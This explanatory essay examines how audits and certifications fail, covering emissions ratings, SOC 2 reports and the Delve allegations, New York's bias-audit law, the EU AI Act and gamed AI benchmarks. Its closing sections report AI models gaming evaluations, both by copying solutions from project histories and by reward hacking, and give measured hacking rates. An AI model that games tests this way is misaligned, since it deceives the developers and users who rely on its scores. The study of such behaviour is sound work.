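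The gap between official and actual emissions has continued to widen. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, Popa (2026) reports EU data for 2024 from 220,000 cars, which emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road against an official 24. According to 4troxoi's *Επίσημο*, the official figure had fallen by 15% from the year before while actual emissions had risen by 5%, and plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

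The calculation assumes that people with a longer electric range drive more on electricity, so a carmaker can lower a plug-in hybrid's official emissions without rigging a test, by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anyone plugs the car in. But in the ICCT's data, the share of driving done on electricity fell as range increased. Tax breaks probably made this worse by attracting drivers who cared more about saving tax than about having a battery. Someone whose employer pays for petrol but not for electricity at home has little reason to charge the car.

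The meters give regulators a back-check on almost every car, compared with 20% of readings in Gujarat, but regulators still have to use it. The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving in 2025 and plans a second correction for 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel that one. The ICCT proposes updating the assumption regularly from the meter data, so that a car's rating would depend on how people had driven similar cars. Carmakers would then gain from persuading customers to plug in, and could no longer improve a rating just by adding electric range that nobody uses.

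## Security and privacy certificates

A regulator reads the results of a stress test or an emissions test, but when one company asks another to prove that it keeps data safe, the answer may go unread.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy appointment-booking software from a start-up. The hospital's list of required documents includes a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses the start-up's security. A clerk with no training in computer security sees that the start-up has attached an 80-page file and ticks the box. People call this checkbox certification. The buyer checks only that the document exists, so the seller looks for the cheapest one the buyer will accept.

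Suppose a careful audit, with the security work needed to pass it, costs the start-up $60,000, and a superficial one costs $10,000. The start-up hopes to make 20 sales a year at a profit of $50,000 each, and any buyer who reads the superficial report will decide not to buy. The careful audit costs $50,000 more, which is the profit on one sale, so it pays for itself only if more than one buyer in 20 reads the report.

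Scytale, which sells compliance software, used billboards and an LED truck at New York's Tech Week in 2026 to tell start-ups that a customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*).

### What each document covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria for SOC 2, and only a licensed accounting firm may issue the report. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

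The company describes its system and lists its controls, for example that it closes a departing employee's accounts within a day. The auditor then designs and runs the tests, and writes up the results and an overall opinion. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls were well designed and in place on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For the control on departing employees, a Type I auditor might read the procedure, while a Type II auditor would pick ten names from the list of everyone who left between January and June and look up when each account closed. If four of those accounts stayed open for weeks, the auditor should report that, but the company would still have a SOC 2 report to send to the hospital's clerk.

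ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls for them and keep reviewing both. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that is normally valid for three years, and makes a shorter visit each year. The certificate is a page or two long and doesn't list the auditor's tests. It may cover just one office or product.

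In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a company's systems. They might discover that changing a number in a web address brings up another patient's record, a fault that an auditor checking procedures could easily miss. But the test has no pass mark, and it covers only the systems and days the company agreed to.

The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work. An accounting firm that issues SOC 2 reports normally has a peer review every three years by another accounting firm that it chooses. The large audit firms had a similar arrangement before Enron.

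### The sites that wanted a seal

Websites bought privacy certificates long before SOC 2 existed. TRUSTe, the best-known American provider, let approved sites display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

He had reason to expect the opposite. A seal helps a site that makes shoppers nervous much more than it helps a famous retailer they already trust. If the certifier checks little, the seal will attract the sites with the most to hide, an effect economists call adverse selection.

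Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. Its software downloaded programs from websites to look for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived. About 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. Sites that offer downloads and sign-ups have more ways to fail than simpler sites, so he repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites and still found a significant difference. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

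TRUSTe could have replied that its seal mainly meant a site disclosed its practices and followed its own privacy policy. A site that openly said it would sell your email address might meet that standard, but few visitors would have understood the seal that way.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe said these were fewer than a tenth of the reviews due in that period. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC didn't have to show that any of the sites had misused data, because the promise of a yearly review was itself false.

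### A breach at a certified company

Card companies such as Visa require everyone who handles card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Large payment processors need a yearly visit from an approved assessor. Most small shops declare their own compliance by filling in a questionnaire.

Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for American shops and restaurants, passed its assessment in April 2008 while attackers were already inside its corporate network. They had got in through a badly written web form in late 2007 and spent about six months finding a way into the separate network that handled payments, according to Julia Cheney's *Heartland Payment Systems* (2010), a paper for the Philadelphia Fed. American prosecutors later put the number of stolen cards at about 130 million.

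Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009. A Visa executive said around that time that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, blamed the assessors and called their audits worthless.

I find Visa's position too convenient. Investigators who know how the thieves got in, and have some 200 detailed requirements to check, will nearly always find one that the company had broken. If every breach proves that the company had stopped complying, no certificate can ever be found inadequate. Heartland's faulty web form was already there on the day the company passed. But Carr's complaint also goes too far, because an assessor who concentrates on the payment network could do that job properly and never examine a form on the corporate network.

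A breach is still some evidence that a certificate was false. Suppose 20% of certified companies don't meet the standard, and that attackers breach 3% of those each year but only 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 certified companies, six of the 200 that don't meet the standard would be breached each year, along with eight of the 800 that do. A breach therefore raises the chance that a company's certificate was false from 20% to 43%, which is a good reason to investigate, but it is still more likely that the certificate was accurate.

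### Delve

Delve, a San Francisco start-up, promised to get companies their SOC 2 reports and other security documents in days instead of months. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, who had dropped out of MIT, founded it in 2023. It raised $32 million in 2025. Insight Partners, which led the round, claimed in *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* that Delve had more than 500 customers.

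That December, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email claiming that Delve was writing their audit reports itself. The email told them about a spreadsheet, open to anyone online, that linked to those confidential reports. In March 2026 someone who claimed to work for one of these clients published a long analysis of the leaked files under the pseudonym DeepDelver. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accuses the company of fraud, which the company denies.

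DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak. One sentence, about software that scans devices, appeared in 493 of them, and another with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The claim that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical is based on the first figure, which counts only one shared sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that clients supplied only a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff, and that everything else came from Delve's template.

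Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates are a fair explanation for shared wording, since two companies that both encrypt their laptops may well describe it in the same words, but they don't explain shared findings. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor supposedly could not test certain controls because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. If 95% of companies get through an audit period without a significant change among key staff, the chance that all 259 would is about two in a million. The sentence about security incidents was also missing the same word in every report.

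The most serious allegation is DeepDelver's claim that some drafts that did not yet describe the client already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion. Kaushik had told clients in an email that the files were drafts, which may be the best defence. An auditor could take a draft that assumes everything is fine, do the tests, and rewrite whatever turned out to be wrong. To find out whether that happened, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and ask the auditors for records of their own tests.

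DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed the drafts, which already carried Accorp's licence number. More than 99% of Delve's clients had supposedly used one of two firms, Accorp and Gradient, in the previous six months, and the article describes Delve's auditors as Indian "certification mills" behind American shell companies. If the allegation is true, the register of approved AI auditors that some lawmakers want would have to require more than a licence.

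The article also reports that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even at $100 an hour, that test would have cost $20,000, but the client says it got only an automated scan. Delve's software also offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which the client could accept with a click.

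DeepDelver was partly at fault, since the client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet while its own customers relied on them. By its account, quite a few of those customers never looked at the report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the client lost several deals because it could not answer honestly.

### Delve's answer

Delve first told its clients that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that their reports were valid. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that on 3 April 2026 the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They believe someone bought Delve's service under false pretences, took internal data and used it for a smear campaign. They also say the posts mix invented claims with cherry-picked screenshots.

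How the files got out has little bearing on whether they are genuine. In the same statement, Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He offered every customer a free new audit and penetration test, and announced a new network of auditors. A company might take these steps just to calm its customers, but they are somewhat at odds with the earlier assurance that the old reports were sound.

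Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc. names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that announced they were moving to rivals. The Tech points out that some of Delve's clients handle health data, so false reports could also have led them to believe they were obeying American health-privacy law when they weren't.

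Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action over a March 2026 data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that five workers and job applicants sued Mercor and also accuse Delve and another supplier, LiteLLM, of negligence. The case is about the breach, so it may never establish who wrote the audit reports. No prosecutor or accountancy regulator appears to have announced a case over the reports.

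### When software collects the evidence

Forging evidence for an audit used to take some work. Suppose a company has to show that its 50 employees completed security training. If they did, the easiest thing to send is the real list, which someone can export in an hour. If they didn't, someone has to invent 50 plausible dates, check that nobody trained before being hired or while on holiday, and make every other document consistent with those dates. Auditors often catch forgers through details that don't match.

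Software removes that difference, because a program can make up 50 consistent records as quickly as it can fetch 50 real ones. It can then do the same for the next 500 customers with almost no extra work, whereas BF Borgers' staff had to copy the old working papers and change the dates. An honest auditor who spends days on tests then has to compete with one who charges only for a signature.

Mass-produced reports share telltale details, such as the same missing word in 259 reports. But a buyer normally sees only one supplier's report, under a confidentiality agreement, and cannot compare it with others. The Delve leak made that comparison possible. An accountancy regulator could compare reports without a leak by collecting a sample from every firm and looking for identical findings, though a language model could vary the wording enough that a simple text search would miss them.

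Automation can also make the checks far better. Suppose a company leaves a customer database open to the internet for ten days in a year. An auditor who looks on one random day has about a 3% chance of noticing, while a program that reads the database's settings daily would catch it on the first day. A program could likewise check every employee's laptop instead of a sample of ten. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, published by an accounting firm with an interest in the matter, grants that automated platforms can make evidence easier to gather. Investors are still funding these platforms. Greenboard, another compliance start-up that went through Y Combinator, announced a $15.5 million investment in May, according to Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026).

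These benefits depend on the program reading the real system. DeepDelver claims that most of Delve's connections to other software were only places to upload screenshots. Delve cites more than 600 automated tests and says the article singled out one manual connection. Even genuine daily tests miss any server the company never connects, and they don't check whether anyone acts on the warnings.

An auditor can partly address this by taking the data directly from the cloud provider, through an account that neither the client nor the software company can edit, and by comparing the list of connected servers with the provider's bills. This is equivalent to the bank confirmation that EY reportedly skipped at Wirecard. The auditor still has to choose the tests and write the conclusions.

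Buyers could make that work worth paying for by asking about the report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking which systems the audit covered, when the testing took place, who did it and what has changed since. The hospital's clerk could ask these questions without security training, but someone else would have to judge the answers.

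## The first legal audits of AI systems

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce a law that makes employers post an audit of their hiring software online. Unlike a SOC 2 security report, which a seller normally shares only with its customers, the audit is public. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

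### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover software that finds people and invites them to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

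The test of weight is a bright-line rule. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34%, and an interview and a work sample 33% each, the law applies. It stops applying if the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, although nearly every applicant would get the same answer. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

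An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so this is still the auditee-pays model.

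The employer must then publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. They can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer does not have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

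### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, which can mean 23 ratios for one tool.

Most readers compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on hiring, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out. In a small group, a single selection can also change the ratio substantially. In one of the city's own examples, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to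 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

An employer with a poor ratio can improve it by sharing an audit. Suppose a second employer uses the same tool and selects 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men:

| Data | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Second employer | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
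| Pooled | 90 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.82 |

The first employer can lawfully publish the 0.82. The city's rules let an employer rely on pooled data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool, and the employers in the pool need not be hiring for similar jobs. Nobody has falsified anything, and a reader cannot calculate the 0.67 from the pooled table.

Pooling has an honest use, since an employer with 30 applicants a year cannot calculate a meaningful ratio alone. It can also make employers look worse than they are. Suppose a bank has 80 female and 20 male applicants and selects 20% of each group, while a software company has 20 female and 80 male applicants and selects 60% of each group. Each employer's ratio is 1, but together they select 28 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.54.

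### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was used in the audit on its website. Several employers had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the results were identical, possibly because the audits pooled data from several employers.

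When real data is too scarce, the law allows auditors to use test data, and the city has set no requirements for it. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so such an audit tends to produce ratios near 1 whatever the tool does.

For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which may not be the employer's cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 6 are women and 14 are men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rate is 1 in the audit but 0.43 for interviews.

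Missing data cause more trouble than any of this, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out some applicants for this reason, and in several they left out more applicants than they included. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, and rejects another 25 people whose sex wasn't recorded. If all 25 were women, the true ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case for the audits that reported how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

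### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers with a vacancy in New York at the time did hardly better, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Most of the 391 employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results apply better to office jobs than to jobs such as warehouse work.

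We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it prefers to keep private, or one on a page that the students missed. An employer may also email the notice after someone applies, so the students, who did not apply, would not have seen it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit or notice and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. Eighteen audits would mean high compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but very low compliance if 300 did.

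The researchers also had Consumer Reports write to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Whether that is good for applicants depends on what replaced the tools.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Clients have a legal reason to withhold a bad result, because a ratio of 0.6 on a company's website is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. A discrimination case can cost far more than a year of violating the audit law, which Wright and colleagues calculate would cost at most $547,500. The threat of federal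 enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, a less favorable result. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit with 22 ratios of at least 0.8 and only one below it still counts toward the 53%. Neither collection includes the audits that employers withheld.

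### An audit of the enforcers

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

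The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, and the staff found at least 17 potential violations.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these bias audits and gains if employers fear enforcement. Limited resources are a fair reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, since a department that loses most test complaints will not see much evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and technical help with its reviews. It declined to look for violations without a complaint,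 to research why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The law appears unchanged. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page for employers and applicants, mentions no amendment.

### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main burden on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The Act treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and exam marking as high-risk. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses itself, whereas New York requires an outside auditor for some hiring tools. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration and adds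 the CE mark, as the maker of a phone charger does.

Outside bodies mainly assess two kinds of AI system. The first is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards. The second is AI in products that already need outside approval, as many medical devices do. The assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to do assessments. The TÜV companies already act as notified bodies for medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them. For biometric systems, a notified body can examine the training data, run its own tests and, if nothing else settles the matter, demand access to the model.

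These official standards, called harmonised standards, also matter for self-assessment. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity: regulators assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This gives providers a reason to aim for the wording of the standard, as Enron did with the 3% rule. But without a standard, neither providers nor regulators could say with much confidence what the Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, means.

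A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider has to write down its reasons and show them to a regulator on request, which New York's employers never have to do. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as software that scores applicants on their personal history.

None of this applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late, and an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore no evidence yet of how honest the declarations will be. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large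 company, but a regulator has to examine the file before it can impose one.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In the meantime, some AI companies show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Like ISO 27001 for security, it covers an organisation's management system, here its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. The certification body checks, for example, that the company has an AI policy, has put someone in charge of it and assesses how its AI systems could affect people.

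The standard sets no limit for a model's error rate or bias. Suppose a vendor tests its hiring model every quarter, as its procedure requires, and finds an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. The responsible manager records the result, explains in writing why the company accepts the risk and sets a date to review it. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the management system works and let the vendor keep its certificate, even though the model still rejects women at a higher rate than men.

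The certificate still has some value, because a vendor with no procedure might never have learned about the 0.6. A buyer could ask for the procedure's test results and check that the certificate covers the product being sold. The certificate doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate quality management standard for that purpose.

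### Access, standards and consequences

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) anticipated many of these weaknesses. They compared audits in fields such as finance, food and medical devices, and concluded that an audit may be little better than the company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and faces few requirements after the audit.

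They considered lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. When HireVue commissioned an audit of its hiring software, the auditor reviewed documents for just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate the data or models. Local Law 144 would not have changed that, because it does not specify how auditors get access to an algorithm or what evidence they should collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Companies often object that access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that other kinds of auditors routinely see confidential material, and that the American standards institute NIST already tests face recognition through an interface that protects the companies' models.

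Access is of limited use if auditors don't agree on what to look for. In one study the paper cites, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes and stop thinking about unusual cases. For AI, Raji and colleagues favour accrediting auditors, having a board like the PCAOB oversee them, and having a regulator or central fund choose or pay them, rather than the companies they audit.

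For consequences, they propose a public register of audit results. In New York, a register would at least have stopped employers from replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, as Gerchick and colleagues saw several do. An alternative to full publication is the PCAOB's practice of keeping some criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. A similar rule for hiring tools would give an employer with a ratio of 0.6 a reason to repair the tool, while the present law mostly encourages it to hide the audit.

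Raji and colleagues admit that they reviewed the evidence on each feature separately, though the features may depend on one another in practice, as the changes in Gujarat probably did.

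## AI evaluations as targets

New York's bias audits examine how a hiring tool treated real applicants. Developers of general-purpose AI models rely mostly on evaluations, which give the model tasks and score what it does. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers use.

An evaluation has three parts: the tasks, the scorer and the software around the model, often called the harness. The tasks might be to fix 500 faults in real software. The scorer might be a crowd of voters, another AI model or a program that checks whether the repaired software works. The harness gives the model each task, lets it run commands and collects its answer. A model that can run its own code and correct its mistakes will usually solve more problems than it would in a single attempt. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also documents the hardware behind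 its results, because hardware may affect a coding score.

A high place on a public leaderboard helps sell a model. Developers also use evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. In a published safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that its model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and applied its strongest safeguards so far. A developer therefore has a reason to want high scores on the benchmarks that customers read and low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will also need test results to support their legally required declaration that the systems are accurate enough.

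### Twenty-seven private versions

Chatbot Arena, the most influential leaderboard of 2025, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer it about 64% of the time.

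*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested several versions of an unreleased model under disguised names. The leaderboard published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 versions and published a single model, in second place. Google had ten private versions in early 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

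The large companies also got more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the contests, while 83 models that anyone can download shared 29.7%. A company can train its models on the questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a fixed set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

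Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the fixed set of questions. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Arena's first response did not address the most interesting complaint, that companies could publish only their best score.

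### The best of several noisy scores

A model's score is its true strength plus some luck, because a limited number of visitors vote on a limited number of questions. Suppose a developer submits several identical versions and publishes only the highest score. If the luck follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 10 points, the published score will on average be too high by these amounts:

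| Identical versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error, and therefore the inflation.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena answered, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points on each score, luck alone would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time. That is a good defence of the voting, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of luck.

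The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and says it fades to zero as new votes arrive. For identical versions, Arena's figure looks much closer to correct, because a gain of 100 points from ten of them would need a standard error of about 65 points.

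Real versions differ in strength, and Arena's note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true strengths of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random error with the same standard deviation. The best score will be about 28 points above the average version, and half of that gap will be due to luck. New votes will remove that half. The other 14 points are real, but they reflect how well the model pleases visitors to one website, and a rival that submitted a single version had no chance to gain them.

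Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck, but readers still won't see the other 26 scores. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, for example at three. Arena's September 2025 policy, issued when the company was called LMArena, limits the leaderboard to generally available models and commits the company to keeping a public log of changes in method.

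### Coding tests with known answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in software. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 from an older set that researchers had built from the public records of 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before a person fixed it. The model succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests that came with the human fix.

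By early 2026 the best published score had risen to 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests checked for details that the description never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

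That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model needs inside knowledge to solve any of them, even a perfect model without it would score only about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve honestly.

OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce parts of problems or of the original repairs, sometimes word for word. Their training data had evidently included some of this material, which is called contamination. This makes the problem of faulty tests worse, because a model that can reproduce the original repair can also supply the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

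Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. It still raises scores as a leaked exam would, probably by different amounts for different models, so it can also change their ranking.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that one too, after the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

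Some tests rejected correct repairs, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The score doesn't show whether it did so through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models gamed the test themselves by copying solutions from the projects' saved histories instead of solving the tasks.

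### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring without doing the task. Models can learn to do this in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a set of programming tasks pass 10% of the time, but one attempt in 100 takes a shortcut that always fools the scorer. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its pass rate, the shortcut's share of attempts grows from 1% to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. The developer sees the score rise rapidly, though nobody there wanted the model to learn the shortcut.

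Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking. But the rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on another benchmark, which is still in development.

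### Three estimates for one model

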